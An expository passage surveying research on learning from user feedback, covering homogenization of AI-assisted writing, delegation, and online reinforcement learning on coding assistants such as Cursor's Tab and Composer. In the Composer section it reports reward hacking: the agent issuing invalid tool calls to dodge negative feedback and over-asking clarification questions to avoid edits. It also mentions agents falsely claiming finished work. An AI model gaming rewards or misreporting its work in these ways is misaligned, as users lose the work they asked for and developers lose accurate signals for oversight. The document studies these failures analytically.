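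Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which fits someone trying to avoid betting videos. But as with the driver at the doughnut shop, the same behaviour could come from someone who has changed her mind and wants the videos back.

The simulated accounts followed one rule and never got tired or found new interests, and Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. A real user may not think avoiding the unwanted videos is worth ten presses.

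Milli describes a way for a platform to learn more from rare button presses. Using data from millions of Twitter users, Milli treated an explicit signal such as "don't show me this" as strong evidence of what a person values, then used a statistical model to estimate how much likes, clicks, replies and other behaviour reveal about value. The platform can apply these estimates to people who never press the button. But if it interprets everyone's behaviour the same way, it will misread people who use the platform in unusual ways, such as someone who replies mainly to posts that make her angry when most people reply to posts they like.

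## Users who settle for the average output

A music app has to infer what a listener wants from what she plays and skips. Someone who asks a chatbot for an article can describe what she wants in as much detail as she likes, but describing it and rewriting the result both take effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023; last revised November 2026) models how much of that effort people choose to put in.

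Their example is a journalist who uses an AI to write faster. She edits the text until it sounds like her when she has time, but if the story is urgent, she accepts more of the AI's wording, and the article may drift from her political leaning. Martin, a native French speaker, has a milder version of the same problem. He told Kellogg Insight for *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023) that Grammarly saves him a lot of time but doesn't write exactly what he would have written.

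### How effort shapes the output

Preferences in the model lie on a single line, which could represent the length of an abstract or the slant of an article. Across the population, they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The AI has learned this distribution and uses it as its prior. Every point on the line represents a competent piece of work, so users care only about how close the output is to their own preference.

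A user with preference θ sends a signal s, which equals θ plus random noise with standard deviation σ_U. The signal stands for her total effort to be understood, including prompts, back-and-forth with the AI and manual edits. It is not an intervention as such, since much of that effort may come before the AI has produced anything to correct. The more effort she makes, the smaller the noise. The AI then produces a weighted average of her signal and the population mean:

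output = (1 − w) s + w μ, where w = σ_U² / (σ² + σ_U²)

If she sends nothing, w is 1 and she gets μ, the default output. Her loss has two parts:

- the fidelity error, which is the expected squared gap between the output and her preference, or w(1 − w)σ² + w²(θ − μ)²;
- the communication cost, −(λ/2) ln w.

The first term of the fidelity error comes from noise in her message, and the second from the pull toward the mean. The parameter λ is high when explaining oneself is slow or the user is in a hurry, and low for an artist who cares about every detail. Each halving of w takes another 0.35λ of effort, so no finite effort removes the pull.

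She can also do the task alone. That has a fixed cost, Γ, and gives her exactly what she wants.

Castro and colleagues assume that users understand the AI and that the AI makes the best possible use of what they tell it. Any loss of individuality in their model therefore comes from users' reasonable decisions about how much effort to make.

### Three groups of users

Users whose preferences are closest to the average accept the default output without telling the AI what they want. Users further from the average explain their preferences, in more detail the further away they are. Those with the most unusual preferences work without the AI, because getting it to understand them would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

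The supplement to the paper gives the best choice of w in closed form. For σ = 1, λ = 1 and a user at distance d from the mean, it reduces to

w = 1 / (1 + √(4d² − 3))

for anyone further from the mean than √0.75, or about 0.87. Everyone closer than that sends nothing, which is 61 per cent of the population. The table sets the mean at 0 and assumes that nobody works alone.

| User's preference | Average output | Fidelity error | Communication cost | Total loss |
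|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

A user whose preference is 2 explains herself quite carefully and still gets outputs that average 1.57. Castro and colleagues call this regression towards the mean, and prove that it affects almost everyone who uses the AI. It holds only on average, because noise in her message would make about one output in seven overshoot her preference.

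The fidelity error is largest for the user at 0.87, at the edge of the group that sends nothing. A typical user loses little because the default already suits her. A very unusual user would lose so much by accepting the default that she either makes the effort to communicate her preference or works alone and loses no fidelity. The user at 0.87 is far enough from the average that the output differs noticeably from what she would have made, but not far enough for communicating her preference to be worth the effort. Her squared error is more than twice that of the user at 2. The total loss also includes effort, so it keeps rising with distance until users start working alone.

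A user at 0.8 doesn't send even a short, vague message, because it would take effort and add noise to an output that is already fairly close. For anyone within about 0.71 of the mean, a sufficiently vague message would make the output worse even if it took no effort.

The size of the third group, the users who work alone, depends on Γ, the penalty for doing so. If Γ is 1, everyone beyond 1.45 works alone, which is about 15 per cent of users, and 24 per cent are in the middle group. If Γ is 0.75 or less, the middle group disappears and users either take the default or work alone. If Γ is 1.4, the value Castro and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, only about one user in 20,000 works alone.

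### Variety falls as effort becomes more costly

Theorem 1 shows that if everyone uses the AI, these choices make the outputs vary less than the preferences behind them, and the variance of the outputs falls strictly as λ rises. The next table shows the same solution for three values of λ, with the variance of preferences fixed at 1.

| λ | Users who would send nothing if they had to use the AI | Average output for a user at 2 | Variance of outputs if everyone uses the AI | Variance if working alone costs 1 |
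|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46% | 1.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 61% | 1.57 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 78% | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The third and fourth columns assume that everyone uses the AI. The last column shows why the theorem's strict decline needs that assumption. When λ is 0.25, almost nobody works alone. When λ is 4, explaining oneself takes so much effort that 32 per cent of users work alone, which restores much of the variety. The outputs are still less varied than the preferences because the other 68 per cent all accept the same default.

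When everyone uses the AI, an easier interface therefore gets individual users closer to what they want and makes the outputs as a whole more varied. But if people can stop using the AI, a slightly better interface can reduce variety by drawing some of them back.

### When the default is not the average

The AI's estimate of the average may be wrong because its makers filtered the training data or used ratings from a small group of people to teach it which answers are better. If the estimate is slightly too high, the users' total loss barely changes, because nearly half of them are now closer to the default. But the outputs still shift, and people who send the AI nothing get the full error. Castro and colleagues prove that the average output never shifts by more than the AI's bias, and approaches the full bias only when explaining and working alone both take prohibitive effort. A small bias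 could therefore spread through a great deal of published text without giving users much reason to complain.

There is evidence that language models' default output is some way from any human average. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to revise 86 student essays, written before ChatGPT existed, using an expert's comments. The models made large changes in much the same direction, even when told to make only minimal edits, whereas the students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction. On a map of the essays' meaning, the models' versions ended up in a region where no human essay had been. A writer who settles for such output gets the model's tendencies, which may not suit anyone in particular.

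The AI can also be wrong about how much people differ. If its prior is too narrow, it gives too little weight to unusual requests, and the people who make them have to explain more or leave. When everyone uses the AI, a prior moderately wider than the population leads to a lower total loss than one that matches it exactly. Castro and colleagues prove this for λ of at least 2σ² and find the same in simulations with lower values. Users who accept the default lose nothing from the wider prior, and unusual users get a better result for the same effort. For an AI company, this means giving distinctive work more weight in training than its share of the population would justify.

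### Retraining on the outputs

People publish what they write with AI, and some of it becomes training data for later models. Castro and colleagues represent this as a loop in which the distribution of one generation's outputs becomes the next generation's prior, while people's preferences stay fixed.

In the example with λ = 1, the first generation's outputs have a variance of 0.53. If we roughly approximate the next prior as a bell curve with that variance, the user at 2 who sends the same message as before now gets 1.31 on average instead of 1.57, because her request is more unusual under the new prior. She can explain more, but recovering everything she lost would take more effort than it's worth to her. Her output therefore moves towards the middle, which makes the next prior even narrower. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization death spiral.

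The real second prior has a spike at the mean, from the 61 per cent of users who sent nothing, and a low hump on either side, from those who made an effort. In the simulations, these humps attract nearby outputs, much as the mean does. The outputs for people who explain themselves are then pulled towards one of a few common alternatives, so outputs can polarise while losing variety overall.

Whether variety disappears completely depends on the most unusual people:

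- If no preference is further than some fixed distance B from the mean, the outputs all become identical after a finite number of rounds. The most that anyone can gain by explaining herself is B², and as the prior narrows, a message clear enough to move the AI eventually costs more than that.
- If there is no such limit and preferences have a finite variance, complete collapse never happens in a finite number of rounds. Someone is always far enough out to find explaining worthwhile. The variance may still shrink towards zero.
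- If extreme preferences are common enough that their variance is infinite, the variance of the outputs stays infinite too.

The normal distribution belongs to the second case. Castro and colleagues believe that variety vanishes in the long run there, but nobody has proved it. Simulations can't settle the question, because a computer has to cut off the tails of the distribution, which turns it into the first case.

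Better interfaces, which lower λ, can reverse the decline if they improve fast enough. Along some sequences of falling λ, the variance of the outputs returns to that of the preferences. Along slower sequences, with bounded preferences, the prior collapses to a single point before explaining becomes easy. The AI then ignores every message, however clear, so later improvements make no difference.

The loop assumes that what people read doesn't change their tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption in a related model, where users pick their favourite among several outputs and their preferences drift towards what the system produces. Castro and colleagues note that such drift could make the spiral worse. It would also make the loss harder to detect, since users whose tastes had moved towards the default would have less to object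 to.

### How people who opt out restore variety

The spiral does not end in collapse when people can work alone at a finite cost. As the AI's outputs become more alike, they suit unusual people less and less, until some of them go back to working alone. Their work enters the training data and widens the next prior. The AI then becomes useful to more people, some of those who left return, and the outputs start to converge again. In a simulation with Γ = 10, the variance fell, rebounded within a couple of rounds and fell again.

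Theorem 4 guarantees a minimum. Nobody accepts an expected squared mismatch greater than Γ, because she would do better alone, so the variance of the outputs can never fall below

E[ max(|θ − μ| − √Γ, 0)² ]

With σ = 1 and Γ = 1, this is 0.15. It takes few people to keep the cycle going. At Γ = 10, even an AI that gave every user the same output would lose only the users more than 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, or about one in 640.

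Which users opt out depends on how hard it is for them to work without the AI. If working alone is only moderately harder for unusual people, the cycle continues. If it is much harder, the most unusual people stay with the AI whatever it produces, only moderately unusual people opt out, and variety settles at a low level. If the most unusual people find it easiest to work alone, as accomplished writers might, variety settles at a fairly high level. Castro and colleagues point out that this protection of variety would weaken if such people lost their skills through relying on AI.

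Whether their work reaches the training data also matters. The model includes everything people produce, by hand or with AI. If a company trained mostly on conversations with its own product, people who had stopped using it would be missing from the data, and the spiral would speed up.

A company can also add human work to the training data on purpose, and whose work it adds matters more than how much. In simulations where everyone used the AI, replacing 1 per cent of each generation's training data with work from the most unusual people kept the variance at 0.57. Replacing 50 per cent with work from people near the average kept it at only 0.05, since that work mostly repeated what the AI already produced by default.

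### Who hands decisions over

A separate model also predicts that unusual people will leave. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, consider someone who can delegate a decision to an AI, study the problem at an attention cost c, or act on a general impression. The AI understands the problem but takes the same action for everybody. If studying the problem reveals everything about it and the AI's errors cancel out across problems, she delegates when

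r²B + (1 − ρ)²θ² < min(V, c)

Here B is the AI's average squared bias, V is how much problems vary and θ is how far her tastes are from the average. The symbols r and ρ describe her beliefs, with r = 1 and ρ = 0 if they are accurate. A lower r means she underestimates the AI's bias, and a higher ρ means she thinks the AI shares her tastes. Since θ² is on the left, people with atypical preferences are less likely to delegate. This follows from the model, and He and colleagues didn't measure whether it is true of real people.

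In January 2025, 300 people made nine economic choices and then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose on a user's behalf. In one task, participants bet an average of 32 out of 100 tokens on a gamble. They expected the AI to bet 36, but it bet 12. People who took more risks themselves also expected the AI to take more. The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and people with more experience of AI did not project their tastes onto it noticeably less.

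Suppose the AI has no bias, V is 1, c is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4. Someone with accurate beliefs would delegate only if her tastes were within 0.71 of the average, while someone who projects her tastes would delegate if they were within 1.18. People who project and fall between these two thresholds delegate decisions they would do better to make themselves. Those just beyond 1.18 have less typical tastes but may end up better off, because they don't make this mistake.

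This casts doubt on Castro and colleagues' assumption that users can predict what the AI will give them. A writer who believes that the AI already shares her taste sees less reason to explain it. If such writers never check the result closely, the group that sends nothing will be larger than the model predicts. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be closer to what people expect on average. But people will probably still project their own tastes onto the AI, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same answer.

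Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and offered 55 of them a chatbot. Twelve of the 55 declined to generate any of their essay with it. This is evidence that some people opt out of AI help, but the study doesn't show whether those people had unusual views or styles, which might explain why they did. Essays that relied heavily on the chatbot were far more likely to stay neutral on the question, and their writers more often said that the result wasn't in their own voice. That resembles regression towards a default, but people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm view may have used it more.

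### What happens when people have a reason to make the effort

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials that come close to varying λ. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

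Most participants with an AI assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. Participants rarely submitted them unchanged, and their final texts were much closer in variety to those of people who wrote alone, though a gap remained on most measures. The originality bonus increased variety among AI users, clearly for the pitches, but the increase for the stories was not statistically significant. Participants who received it kept using the AI but copied less of its text.

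This loosely fits the prediction that people recover variety when effort is worth more to them, but the bonus rewarded being different from other people, which a writer can do without being true to her own taste. In these trials, participants with more experience of AI relied on its suggestions more and produced more similar texts, even though experience may make it easier to explain oneself to an AI.

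*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that shared AI tools can make people express and assemble their solutions in more similar ways without necessarily narrowing the strategies they pursue. A model that places preferences along a single dimension can't represent this. But if people save their effort for what they care about most, we would expect wording to converge before ideas do.

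### Letting the AI ask

Martin suggested to Kellogg Insight that an AI could ask a few questions before it starts, or offer two contrasting versions to choose from. Either would shift some of the work of explaining from the user to the AI, but the user would still have to respond.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, work out when asking is worthwhile. In the simplest case, users belong to one of two camps that disagree about every feature of the output, and answering a question is as unwelcome as one wrong guess. Suppose one user in ten is in the smaller camp and the output has three features. An AI that guesses the majority's taste gets 0.3 features wrong on average. This is less than one, so not asking is better on average, but the AI gets all three features wrong for everyone in the smaller camp. With 30 features, it would get 3 wrong on average, so asking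 one question would be better.

An AI that serves the average user well can therefore fail a small minority every time, as the household robot did when most owners liked having their cupboards reorganised. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test how caring about such users changes the best number of questions to ask. Each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions were best for average welfare, but the best number rose to nine and then to all ten as the worst-off users were given more weight.

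Questions and prompts both rely on people putting their tastes into words, which may not be the best way to convey them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of participants conveyed their preferences to an AI at least as well through choices as through written instructions.

Participants who chose the AI that worked from written instructions expected it to match them better, but on average it matched them worse. This is encouraging for learning from interventions, which are also choices, although the participants chose between options rather than correcting an AI's work.

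### From total effort to interventions

In the model by Castro and colleagues, the option to work alone most resembles an intervention. When explaining is so laborious that the middle group disappears, each user either accepts the default or spends a fixed amount of effort to get exactly what she wants. The thermostat owner faces the same choice when she decides whether to turn the dial. Users who accept the default correspond to her region of silence, where she leaves the dial alone.

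The loss of variety therefore occurs here too. In the thermostat example, preferred temperatures have a variance of 4, but the temperatures people end up with have a variance of 3.88 if overriding costs 1, 3.21 if it costs 4, and 1.05 if it costs 16. The finding about who gets the worst match also holds, since the person who prefers 21.9 degrees and leaves the dial at 20 is just below the threshold for overriding.

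When users do correct a system, the result regresses towards the mean only if their corrections are vague. A push on a robot's arm gives a rough idea of where the owner wants the glass, so a robot that combines the push with a prior will put the glass somewhere between her preferred place and the usual one. This doesn't happen with a thermostat that obeys the dial, because the dial specifies an exact temperature.

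The model's AI uses the clarity of a message to decide how much to trust it, but infers nothing about the sender from her effort. That effort is useful evidence when learning from interventions. In the example with λ = 1, only people exactly 2 away from the mean choose the level of effort that gives w = 0.22. An AI that could measure effort and knew how users decide could therefore work out how far each user was from the mean, at least until users learned to exploit this. The model also covers only a single task, so it leaves out repeated corrections by one person.

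The retraining spiral depends on which data the machine's makers keep. If they retrain a thermostat on the final settings in every home, the average is still 20 degrees, the same people override it, and the variance stays at 3.21 however often they retrain. If they discard the days with overrides as faulty data, every remaining setting is 20, and the variety is gone after one round.

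## Coding assistants trained on what users accept and reject

Programmers accept, change and undo machine-written code all day, which gives the makers of coding assistants a huge record of reactions to learn from. Cursor, an AI code editor, has published two accounts of training on that record while people work. The first, from 2025, covers Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The second, from March 2026, covers Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. SpaceX has since paid $60 billion for the company, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product took the name Grok Build in November.

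### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab makes a prediction every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it shows the prediction, she can press the Tab key to accept it or simply carry on typing. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their solution with three rewards:

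- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts;
- −0.25 for a suggestion that she rejects;
- 0 for showing nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so the model does better to withhold the second. To set a different cut-off, τ, a designer would give 1 − τ for an acceptance and −τ for a rejection. Without a reward for acceptance, the model could only lose points by making suggestions, so it would never make any, just as the lander avoids stops by not landing.

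The cut-off implies that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless ones. Someone who easily loses her train of thought might want one useful suggestion for every useless one, which would put her cut-off at 50 per cent. In practice, Cursor's reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code, but Cursor, rather than the user, still decides how heavily to penalise distractions.

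GitHub Copilot, an older assistant, handled the problem with a separate filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that it scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped those that scored below 15 per cent. Jackson and colleagues wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they used a policy gradient:

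∇J = E[ R(s, a) ∇ ln π(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, R is the reward for one suggestion, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s. Each update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions that come from the current model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, so each round covers at least 25 million requests.

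According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If users otherwise worked in the same way, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate was 30 per cent, for example, rejections fell from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have shown.

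Tab's suggestions take effect only if the programmer accepts them, whereas the dishwasher robot goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Rejecting a suggestion takes almost no effort, so programmers don't withhold objections to save effort, the way people do with the robot. But a suggestion also counts as rejected when the programmer is too absorbed to read it.

Timing also affects whether she accepts a suggestion. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month test in which delaying code suggestions in response to feedback raised acceptance from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent. It also cites evidence that programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. A line of suggested code is presumably a much milder interruption, but she could just as easily reject it for its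 timing as for its content. Tab doesn't have to distinguish between these reasons, since it only needs to predict whether showing the suggestion is worthwhile, but anyone using the same data to learn how a programmer likes her code written would have to.

### A new version every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code on the user's behalf. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They train on real users instead, in a cycle of four steps:

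1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's interactions with the current version, and converts their responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's weights accordingly.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The feedback is noisy, and progress shows up only in large batches. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users and reports these changes:

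| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

A dissatisfied follow-up is an intervention because the user chooses to write it, while an edit that stays in the codebase usually means only that the user did not intervene. Cursor doesn't report starting levels or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how large these improvements are.

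Evidence from outside the company suggests caution about treating edits that stay as a sign of good code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. Of the agents' code, 59.4 per cent survived into commits, the saved versions of a project. The share was 55.9 per cent when person and agent wrote the code together and 65.0 per cent when the agent wrote practically all of it. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure may reflect better code or less scrutiny.

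Their security data support the second explanation. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written ones. The projects may have differed in other ways, but people kept the less secure code more often. A model trained to produce edits that users keep would be rewarded both when its work is good and when users are inattentive.

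### Fewer complaints without better work

Composer twice learned to avoid negative feedback without improving. In the first case, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples produced no negative feedback.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that an agent earns 1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 30 per cent chance of success. Trying earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0, so the broken call looks better. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, trying is again the better choice.

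In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify her request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share, but did not publish the new formula.

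Both tricks let the agent earn zero reward by avoiding work, just as Tab earns zero by showing nothing. This is intended for Tab, because its users haven't asked for a suggestion and showing nothing is often best. Composer users have asked for work, so earning zero by avoiding it is a loophole.

It is hard to tell from complaints alone how often a coding agent should ask questions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 per cent wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. An agent penalised for every question might ask even less often.

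Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real people makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people who are trying to get something done will object, and their objections alert developers to the problem. This is a reasonable argument about faults that users notice. But Cursor discovered that its model was asking too many questions by monitoring the editing rate, and a fault that nobody notices produces no complaints at all. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said they often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken, and 51 per cent had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. A model could therefore reduce complaints either by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are harder to see. Nothing suggests that Composer did the latter,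 but the two measures of user reaction in Cursor's test would improve either way.

### Longer tasks and one model for everyone

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to increasingly work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

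Users who judge only the whole result can't object to an intermediate step that would have turned out fine. But a rejection that comes so late doesn't show where the work went wrong, and an afternoon's work may contain 200 edits. The verdict is also less clear if the user can't judge the result. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 55 per cent found large changes across several files difficult to review, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Developers in that position may run the program, see that it works and accept everything else unread.

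Cursor trains one Composer for all its users. A user can steer it within a session through her instructions and the code it reads, but her complaint changes the underlying model only as one small part of a very large batch, and everyone else gets the same change. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work whose coding habits differ from the general pattern. Those versions would still not be tailored to individuals, and colleagues disagree about code too. Cursor also says that Grok 4.5, a general model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between developers and agents.

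### How often people object

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, gives a rare breakdown of how senior engineers replied to a coding assistant they used for their daily work. A language model classified each reply in about 536,000 rounds of conversation. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the replies were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. When the assistant gets something right, people usually move on to the next request without comment.

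The objections were also clearer than the neutral replies. The classifier was highly confident about 81.8 per cent of the negative replies but only 18.7 per cent of the neutral ones, partly because it was instructed to choose "neutral" whenever a reply was ambiguous.

The Qwen team then tested how useful these replies were for training. A model trained to imitate all the recorded work scored an average of 41.8 per cent on three coding benchmarks. Leaving out everything the engineers had objected to lowered the score to 37.2 per cent, probably because rejected work still contains a lot of competent code. Keeping the rejected work but giving it slightly less weight raised the score to 44.4 per cent.

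A third method did better by pushing the model away from rejected work. For each stretch of work y that followed a request x, it computes how much more likely the new model is to produce y than the original model π₀ was:

r = ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x)

Training raises r for stretches that users approved of and lowers it for those they objected to, relative to a running average. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real projects, this method solved 59.8 per cent of problems, against 54.2 per cent for plain copying. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent. Corrections were more useful as comparisons than as examples to copy or discard, as with Cai and colleagues' car.

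The comparison excludes neutral stretches, but the model still learns to copy them, so the method in effect treats the lack of a complaint as mild approval. This is reasonable if most of the uncriticised work is good, but it would also preserve any habit that people dislike but don't think worth mentioning.

Most objections were to faults that almost anyone would notice and want fixed. Errors in carrying out the task made up 56.6 per cent, and misunderstood requests another 21.1 per cent. Training on these objections can make an assistant more competent without teaching it much about how engineers' tastes differ.

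People object much more often in words than by stopping the agent. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 per cent of turns, where a turn is the work it does in response to one message. After 45.7 per cent of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A learner that counted only interruptions would therefore miss about nine in ten objections. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so waiting for the agent to finish is usually easier than interrupting it. The rate of objections in words was more than twice the rate of negative replies in the Qwen data, perhaps because the programmers and the rules for classifying replies were different.

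### What an approval is worth

For much of its history, Claude Code asked for permission by default before taking actions such as running a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

A permission prompt halts the work until the user answers, and approving is the quickest way to resume it. To reject a command, the user has to read it, decide what is wrong with it and often explain what she wants instead. An approval is therefore closer to not objecting than to praise, although it does require a keystroke.

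Users could approve 97 per cent of commands even if they read each one carefully, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands are probably safe and routine. But such a high rate limits how much anyone can learn from the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. At a 97 per cent approval rate, the average answer carries at most 0.19 bits, compared with 0.96 bits for an answer to a plan. People may reject plans more often because a plan leaves more to disagree about, and because it comes before the agent has done the work, when changing direction wastes less effort.

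An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence of habit. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

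These figures can be used to estimate how much an approval or rejection should change the probability that a command is dangerous. The table shows the results if 1 command in 100 is dangerous and people reject 3 per cent of harmless commands, roughly the overall rejection rate among real users.

| Point in the session | Dangerous commands refused | Chance of danger after an approval | Chance of danger after a rejection |
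|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 0.86% | 5.4% |
| Average | 13.6% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.98% | 1.7% |

An approval barely moves the estimate from its starting point of 1 per cent, and moves it even less late in a session. At the average rate, about 13 approvals would cancel out one rejection, but only if each were a separate judgement. Thirteen approvals from someone who always presses the same key are much weaker evidence. Rejections also become weaker evidence when people stop reading, because a larger share of them are mistakes or whims.

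The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who had seen 50 prompts may also have clicked through them quickly from the start. If so, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent overstates how much each person's attention declined. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most permission prompts with an automatic check, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. When the check replaces a prompt, the user no longer gives an approval that a model could learn from.

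Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A user makes this choice once, perhaps out of irritation, but a training system that recorded every later command as accepted would count it hundreds of times.

Wu and colleagues' survey, which is independent of Anthropic, also found that many people approve actions without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70 per cent against 43 per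 cent). The respondents described their own habits and were not a representative sample, but these results make it hard to attribute habitual approval to ignorance or general carelessness.

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the type of work accounted for only 2.1 per cent. The same approval may therefore be a considered judgement from one user and a reflex from another. A user's other behaviour offers some clues about which it is. For instance, developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without a close look.

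### Why an experienced user's interruption may mean more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

A beginner who approves each step when the agent asks can do so by reflex. An experienced user who interrupts the agent has to notice a problem unprompted and decide that it won't resolve itself, so her interruption can't be a reflex in the same way. Its timing also indicates what caught her attention.

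Experts may also be better at recovering when a session goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. After adjusting for the type of work and its estimated value, sessions led by experts ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. This supports giving experts' corrections more weight, but expertise here means knowledge of the task, which someone can have on their first day with Claude Code. The expertise rating, which was assigned by a model, was also partly based on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent the user, so it already includes some skill at correcting.

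The rise in interruptions may have other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered beginners towards approving each step. The comparison also involves people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions within months of signing up are probably unusual in other ways.

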